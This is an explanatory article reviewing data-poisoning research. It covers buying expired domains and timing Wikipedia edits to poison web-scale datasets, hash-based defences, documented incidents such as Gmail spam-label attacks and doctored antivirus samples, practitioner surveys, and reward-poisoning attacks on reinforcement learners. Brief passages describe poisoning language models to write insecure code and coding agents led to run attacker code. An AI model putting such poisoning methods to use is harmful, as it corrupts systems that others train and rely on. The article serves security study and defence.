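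The researchers didn't poison any data. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, and a page on each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner.

### Would the poisons have worked?

To avoid harming anyone, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing only images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model to match images with captions, which lets it classify an image by choosing the class name that fits best. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. In a separate test, the same number of poisoned images made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

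The 60% figure is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten target classes. The model also isn't a supervised classifier in the usual sense, because it learns from captions that software extracted from web pages. The experiment still shows that an attacker who can't change the captions can do targeted damage with far less than 0.01% of the data.

Compared with laboratory budgets, 0.01% of LAION-400M is a small share but a large number of images. The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark lets the attacker alter 1% of the training set, which is a hundred times the share but only 500 images. Carlini and colleagues also calculated what $1,000 would buy. The image counts below follow from their percentages, which are minimums:

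| Dataset | Images | Share for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 200 |

The LAION-400M share matches the 0.05% poisoning rate at which gradient matching flipped most of its ImageNet targets. The three face datasets most resemble the laboratory attacks because each image is labeled with a person's name. An attacker could have controlled about 600 of FaceScrub's images, which is slightly more images than the benchmark allows but a smaller share of the dataset. But Carlini and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the face datasets. The attacker could also control only the images on expired domains, and few of these may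 show the right person.

### Temporary edits to Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from scheduled copies of a website. Many language models are trained on copies of Wikipedia, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could therefore predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker made a harmful edit just before the article was copied, the copy would keep it even after an editor removed it from the live page.

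"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing each one just before a snapshot is taken. The estimate comes from past editing records, not test edits. The paper acknowledges that limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on suspicious accounts, would probably stop anyone reaching that share. Those limits matter less if the attacker targets only a few articles, and a failed attempt could be repeated at the next snapshot.

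### What the maintainers changed

The remedy for the expired domains is to check each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the original file. Any change to the file changes the hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M but not COYO-700M, began to publish a hash for each image. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

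A hash can't distinguish poisoning from harmless changes such as resizing. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only matching images would therefore lose more than half of those available. Hashes also protect users only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

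### Looking for poisons in the datasets

To see whether anyone had already used the attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. Among the CC3M domains hosting more than ten images, they found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed since the dataset's release. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

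This is good evidence against a large, crude attack on those two datasets, but weaker evidence against a careful one. The search would miss an attacker who had owned a website all along, and the comparison of LAION images ignored changes too small to affect a measure of what each picture shows. Changes made by clean-label poisons could be that small.

### The incidents that people cite

Cinà and colleagues write that several sources confirm that poisoning already happens in practice. Their examples include Tay, a chatbot rather than a classifier, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after it posted offensive messages. According to The Next Web (2016), Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain the vulnerability. By the company's account the attack was deliberate, but it's unclear whether it involved training, and if Tay only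 repeated what users typed, it was not poisoned. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases as well as repeating them.

Cinà and colleagues also cite a 2020 incident in which people who searched Google for "Jewish baby strollers" saw pictures of portable ovens, an antisemitic reference to the Holocaust. They describe this as extremists submitting wrongly labelled images to poison the search engine. But according to JTA's report at the time, *A Google search for 'Jewish baby strollers' yields anti-Semitic images*, researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute couldn't tell whether a coordinated campaign or a circulating meme had caused the results, though they found posts from 2017 that deliberately paired the words with the pictures. Google said that its system mainly matches a query to the words beside an image, and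 that no real product of that name existed to compete with the offensive pages. If so, the posts could have changed the results by adding to the images available to the search engine, without any model learning something false.

Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These were deliberate attacks on the training of a real supervised classifier, but the spammers attacked the labels, not the wording of the messages. Bursztein doesn't report how much damage they did. His suggested defences include limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new model with the old one before releasing it.

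Spammers therefore did try to poison filters, in this case by reporting spam as "not spam" rather than with a dictionary attack. This is easier and gets the spam delivered, which is what a spammer usually wants.

### Doctored files at the antivirus companies

The best-documented case of altered inputs comes from antivirus software. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined ordinary printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who ran the company's malware research, found that someone had added bad code to the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious, and its program then treated the clean original as malicious too because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of files altered in this way.

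Batchelder's account appears in a 2015 Reuters report, which iTnews published as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Executives at two other companies described similar attacks. Avast had found doctored network drivers, and AVG had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, until early 2013.

The method resembles a clean-label targeted attack. The attacker submits a file very similar to the target, someone else correctly labels it malicious, and the system extends that label to the target. As far as the executives' accounts show, the attack required no optimisation. The executives also don't say whether a trained classifier or a simpler matching rule made the mistake, so it may not have involved machine learning.

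Thousands of altered files are hard to explain as an accident, but nobody has proved who made them. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had done this to harm its competitors. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied it and said an unknown source had attacked it in the same way in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer files. The head of a Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told Krebs on Security (2015) that his company and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose firms that copied others' verdicts without checking them.

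AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a later case that also involved VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs and shares the results. After a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family, researchers at McAfee found that someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample. Some of the variants couldn't even run, but VirusTotal's results still listed them as part of the family. Somebody clearly made the variants on purpose, but the entry doesn't give a motive or identify a model that trained on them or made errors as a result.

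Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown how such a weakness could affect machine learning. They add small malicious-looking patterns to harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines flag them. A classifier that takes its labels from those engines then trains on harmless apps labelled "malicious". Their work demonstrates the attack on realistic data and does not report a real incident.

Publicly reported incidents are a biased sample of poisoning attacks. Offensive messages and broken printers attract attention, whereas a victim could easily overlook a targeted attack. Companies also choose what to disclose. News reports and surveys may also use the term "poisoning" for cases where no model learned from the data.

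### Reports from 2025 and 2026

A non-exhaustive search for cases from 2025 and 2026 found no optimised attack on a deployed supervised classifier. The closest is a case that the security company Trend Micro describes as a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model running in the cloud. Trend Micro presents it as part of a trend of attacks on the servers and software around AI models, so it may be closer to a break-in than to the attacks in the research literature.

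Most of the recent warnings concern language models and rely on demonstrations. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* described how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, made a model write code with a serious security flaw. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and model files could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

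TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who openly want to poison real training data, hoping to make these models useless. This is evidence of motive, but doesn't show that they have damaged a model.

### What practitioners worry about

Surveys can reach organisations that never publish their incidents. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, speaking to a developer and a security specialist at each, who in some cases were the same person. They went through a list of attacks on machine learning and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, ahead of six for model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

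Cinà and colleagues cite this as evidence that poisoning is industry's largest concern about machine learning. The interviews support a narrower claim, because the organisations chose from a list of attacks on models. Their main security concerns were conventional. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks.

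Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have ranked first partly because of Tay, which one financial company mentioned. If so, the ranking partly reflects publicity about an incident that may not have involved poisoned training data. The sample also had no startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, where people have more reason to worry about attackers.

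In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used an anonymous questionnaire to survey 139 practitioners about their experiences and worries. They found most participants through their own contacts and online communities. Before mentioning any attack, they asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their work. Participants mentioned poisoning seven times, general data concerns such as leaks 52 times, and ordinary computer security such as access control 35 times. Poisoning ranked first only when participants rated descriptions of specific attacks on machine learning.

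The questionnaire also asked whether anyone had ever got round the participant's AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but most of their descriptions had little to do with attacks on models:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion, two of them possibly accidental | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other computer security problems | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

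One of the two poisoning replies said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described employees at a partner company who feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. These insiders poisoned the data through its labels, which required none of the mathematics in the earlier sections. Cinà and colleagues also cite this survey as confirmation that poisoning happens in practice. It provides some confirmation, but only through these two short descriptions, neither of which mentions altered inputs.

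Another reply shows that an accident can look like an attack. One participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter had caused a very common family of malware to dominate the training data, making a new model worse than the old one.

These numbers don't show how often poisoning actually occurs. Nine people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work, which suggests that the sample leans towards people interested in it. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so Grosse and colleagues think they may have underestimated how often attacks occur. The nine unclear replies could also include some poisoning, and victims of successful targeted attacks may not have noticed them. A newer user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry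 and Academia* (2026), extends this kind of research to academics, but participants still can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

The participants' reasons for dismissing poisoning may be more informative than the rankings. The most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. One participant's company, for example, trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself. Someone who buys expired domains can't tamper with that data, but could replace the images that another company downloads from a public list of URLs.

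## The assumptions about the attacker, and what changed with reinforcement learning

Access to the training data is only one of the things a researcher has to assume when designing an attack. They must also decide what the attacker can change, who labels the result, how much the attacker knows and what counts as success. Three of the best-known papers on supervised learning made quite different choices:

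| | Nelson and colleagues, 2008 | Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker may change** | Adds emails, choosing the body but not the header | Adds points with any features in an allowed range | Adds slightly altered images |
| **Who sets the labels** | The victim, who always labels the attack emails "spam" | The attacker | An honest annotator |
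| **What the attacker knows** | Anything from just the language of the victim's mail to the exact email to block | The learning algorithm and the training data | The network and its weights, but not the training data |
| **Goal** | Block legitimate mail in general, or one chosen email | Raise the error in general | Give one chosen image a chosen wrong label |
| **How success is measured** | Share of legitimate emails marked "spam" or "unsure" | Loss on validation data and error on test data | Share of targets that get the chosen label |

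Between 2012 and 2018, the attacker's assumed goal changed from general damage to one chosen error, and the attacker was no longer assumed to control the labels. Biggio and colleagues had already named the need to control labels as a limitation of their attack. Shafahi and colleagues noted that a general fall in accuracy makes an attack easy to detect.

The 2008 paper doesn't fit this trend, because its attack emails were correctly labelled and its focused attack had a single target. Shafahi and colleagues describe the older attacks as indiscriminate, which is true of the dictionary attack but not of the focused one. Nelson and colleagues noted that someone who could get attack emails labelled as legitimate might mount a more powerful attack, such as getting spam into the inbox.

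The 2018 attacker doesn't need the labels or the training data but does need the network's weights, so they aren't simply weaker than the 2012 attacker. The test of success is also stricter, since the attack fails if the target gets a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

### What the three papers share

All three papers assume that the victim model learns from a finite set of examples, collected before training or, for the spam filter, between retrainings. The model's choices don't affect which examples it gets. It makes one prediction per input, and the researchers measure harm by counting wrong predictions.

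The spam filter would be an exception if the victim retrained it only on the messages it misclassified, because its next training data would then depend partly on its decisions. But Nelson and colleagues trained it on all the mail in their experiments.

### Learning by acting

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a number. The agent uses this experience to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that should bring the highest total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its value if it comes one step later and 81% if two steps later.

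*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, A and B. In either state, staying earns a reward of 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. An agent that always stays collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If it moves once and then stays, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is always to stay. These totals are called Q-values. An action's Q-value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

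The assumptions that the three supervised papers share mostly fail in this setting:

- **The agent's actions decide what data it sees next.** An attacker who changes its behaviour early on also changes what it learns from later. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which still cites the 2012 attack, considers poisoning particularly dangerous in reinforcement learning because training relies on this interaction.
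- **The attacker has more to corrupt than inputs and labels.** *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks on the rewards, on the agent's actions before they take effect, and on how the environment responds.
- **Harm builds up over a sequence of actions.** One bad action may cost little or lead to many more. Researchers therefore measure lost reward, or how closely the agent follows a policy that the attacker has chosen.

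### Altering the frames of a video game

The papers of 2006 to 2012 set out the supervised version of the problem before anyone attacked a deep reinforcement learner. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked an agent that was learning to play Pong. But Shafahi and colleagues did not publish feature collision until April 2018, more than a year later.

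The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from images. The attacker could make small changes to the pixels of the game's frames but could not change the score. The attacker first trained a separate network to lose by rewarding it with the negative of the score. While the agent was training, the attacker found the action this network would take in each new frame, then altered the frame so that the agent would rate that action highest. The attacker didn't know the agent's weights, so they designed the changes on a replica that learned from the same observations.

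A deep Q-network learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the next state, so a misleading frame also corrupts what it learns about the previous frame. The attacked agent's reward soon fell below a normally trained agent's, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

Behzadan and Munir took their method from evasion attacks on image classifiers. The attacker misleads the network as it is at each step and doesn't calculate how a change will affect the rest of training, so there is no bilevel problem. This may be why later researchers classify the attack in different ways. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, group it with attacks on policies that have finished training. Cinà and colleagues list it as poisoning, and *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017),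 a follow-up to the Pong paper, describes it as acting at training time.

The agent was learning throughout, so it makes sense to call this a training-time attack. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the bad play the agent had learned. Behzadan and Munir measured its reward while they were still altering the frames, and the altered frames could also have made it lose by misleading it as it played. Testing the trained agent on unaltered frames would have separated the two effects.

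### Changing the rewards in a fixed dataset

Ma and colleagues wrote in 2019 that data poisoning had been applied to supervised learners and bandits (simple learners that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards), but not yet to reinforcement learners. They didn't cite the Pong attack. Zhang and colleagues later traced reward poisoning to two papers from 2008 and 2009, whose titles use the term "policy teaching".

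Ma and colleagues kept the bilevel problem. Their victim learns from a fixed batch of records, each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates from these how the environment works, then calculates the best policy. The attacker can change only the rewards and wants the victim to learn a particular policy $\pi^\dagger$:

$$\min_{r}\; \|r - r^0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = \arg\min_{R} \sum_t \big(r_t - R(s_t, a_t)\big)^2, \quad \{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\, \hat R, \hat P).$$

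Here $r^0$ are the original rewards, $r$ the altered ones, and $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ the victim's estimates of the rewards and of how the environment moves between states. $V$ is a policy's expected discounted reward under those estimates. Unlike the 2012 attacker, this one chooses the result in advance and looks for the smallest change that produces it, as Mei and Zhu's attacker did with classifiers in 2015.

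In the two-state example, the batch has four records, one for each action in each state. To make the victim always move, the attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. The changes are this large because Ma and colleagues required moving to beat staying by a margin of 1. Changing each reward by slightly more than 0.5 would have been enough to reverse the preference.

With finitely many states and actions and a fixed margin, the attacker's problem is convex, so the attacker can find the smallest changes that work, whereas the 2012 attack could stop at a local maximum. Ma and colleagues also proved that some set of rewards can produce any target policy, as long as each action appears in the data at least once in each state.

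They also attacked a simulated vehicle that had learned from 400 records to drive to a particular point, and made it drive close to a different point. The attack changed the rewards by about 0.04 on average, while the rewards themselves were typically about 5.6 in size. These changes are small, but the attacker could alter every record. An attacker who instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes can leave most records unchanged.

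This version of reinforcement learning is close to supervised learning, because the dataset is finite and the agent's behaviour can't affect it. But changing one reward can alter the agent's decisions in other states. When Ma and colleagues attacked an agent finding its way across a grid, the largest changes to rewards were mostly near the start, where rewards contribute more to the Q-values.

### Changing the rewards while the agent learns

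Zhang and colleagues also gave up the fixed dataset. Their agent learns as it acts, and the attacker adds an amount $\delta_t$, no larger than $\Delta$ in either direction, to each reward before the agent receives it. After each step the agent updates its Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ the next state. The attacker sees the Q-values and wants the agent to follow a chosen policy in as many steps as possible.

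If $\Delta$ is small enough, no attack of this kind can succeed in the long run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding $\Delta$ to every reward forever raises a Q-value by $\Delta + 0.9\Delta + 0.81\Delta + \ldots = 10\Delta$, and subtracting it lowers one by the same amount. The attacker can therefore shift two Q-values relative to each other by at most $20\Delta$. In the two-state example they differ by 1, so the agent eventually learns to stay if $\Delta$ is below 0.05. (The proof requires that the agent keeps trying every action and that its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.)

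Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack is possible above a higher threshold, which is 0.95 in this example. Between the two thresholds, the theorems don't determine whether an attack is possible, although the batch calculation shows that slightly more than 0.5 is enough here. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is much better than the others.

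Their experiments show how much it matters that the agent's actions determine the data it learns from. In one, the agent moves along a row of five states with a goal at the right end, and the attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left end. An agent learning to go right seldom visits the left end, so an attacker who fixes the altered rewards in advance has few chances to teach it to hit the wall. An adaptive attacker, who watches the agent's Q-values, can first reward it for going left and then teach it to hit the wall.

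In runs of 100,000 steps, the agent's Q-values still disagreed with the attacker's policy for an average of 9,430 steps under an attack with fixed rewards and $\Delta = 0.2$, compared with about 30 under an adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$. The difference in $\Delta$ explains only part of this gap, because raising $\Delta$ helped the fixed attacks only slightly. At $\Delta = 0.1$, however, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

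Zhang and colleagues conclude that attack time grows exponentially with the number of states for fixed rewards, but only polynomially for adaptive ones. The exponential figure in their theorem is an upper limit for one particular attack, so it doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow. Their simulations with 3 to 12 states support the conclusion, since the time taken by even the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially. The polynomial guarantee requires a large $\Delta$ and only a few states where the attacker cares what the agent does.

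In reinforcement learning, the bilevel problem becomes a control problem. In the supervised version, the attacker chooses the poisons and then the victim trains. In reinforcement learning, the best change to a reward depends on what the agent has learned so far, and it affects where the agent goes next. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second reinforcement learner as the attacker, with the victim's Q-values as part of its state and the reward change $\delta_t$ as its action. When trained from scratch, this attacker never got the victim to learn all the actions they wanted. When it started from their hand-designed attack, it cut the number of steps needed from 30 to 13.

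### Which environments can be attacked cheaply

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, asked when an attacker can enforce a policy without having to keep changing the rewards at the same rate. An environment is vulnerable if the total change the attacker must make grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

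Such an attacker leaves the reward for the desired action unchanged and changes only the rewards for other actions. In the two-state example, they could leave the reward for moving at 0 and report −1 for staying. Once the agent has learned to move, the attacker has almost no rewards left to change.

This doesn't work in every environment. Suppose the agent estimates rewards as a linear function of each action's features, and the features of the attacker's preferred action are exactly halfway between those of two other actions. In a one-step task, the preferred action's estimated reward is then always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both, whatever rewards the attacker reports. (The convex polytope attack on image classifiers uses the same geometry to the attacker's advantage.) Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that, in environments with this linear structure,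 solving a convex optimisation problem shows whether an attacker can enforce a given policy. As in Ma and colleagues' attack, the problem is to find rewards that would make the attacker's policy the best by some margin. If there are none, attacks that change the rewards only a little in total fail even against a standard learner with no defence.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a network to find features that made the tasks approximately linear. The attacker succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classified as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classified as robust. But the learned features varied between training runs, and the same task could be vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another. The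 result therefore applies to a task as represented by particular features, and the researchers caution that it may not hold for the original task.
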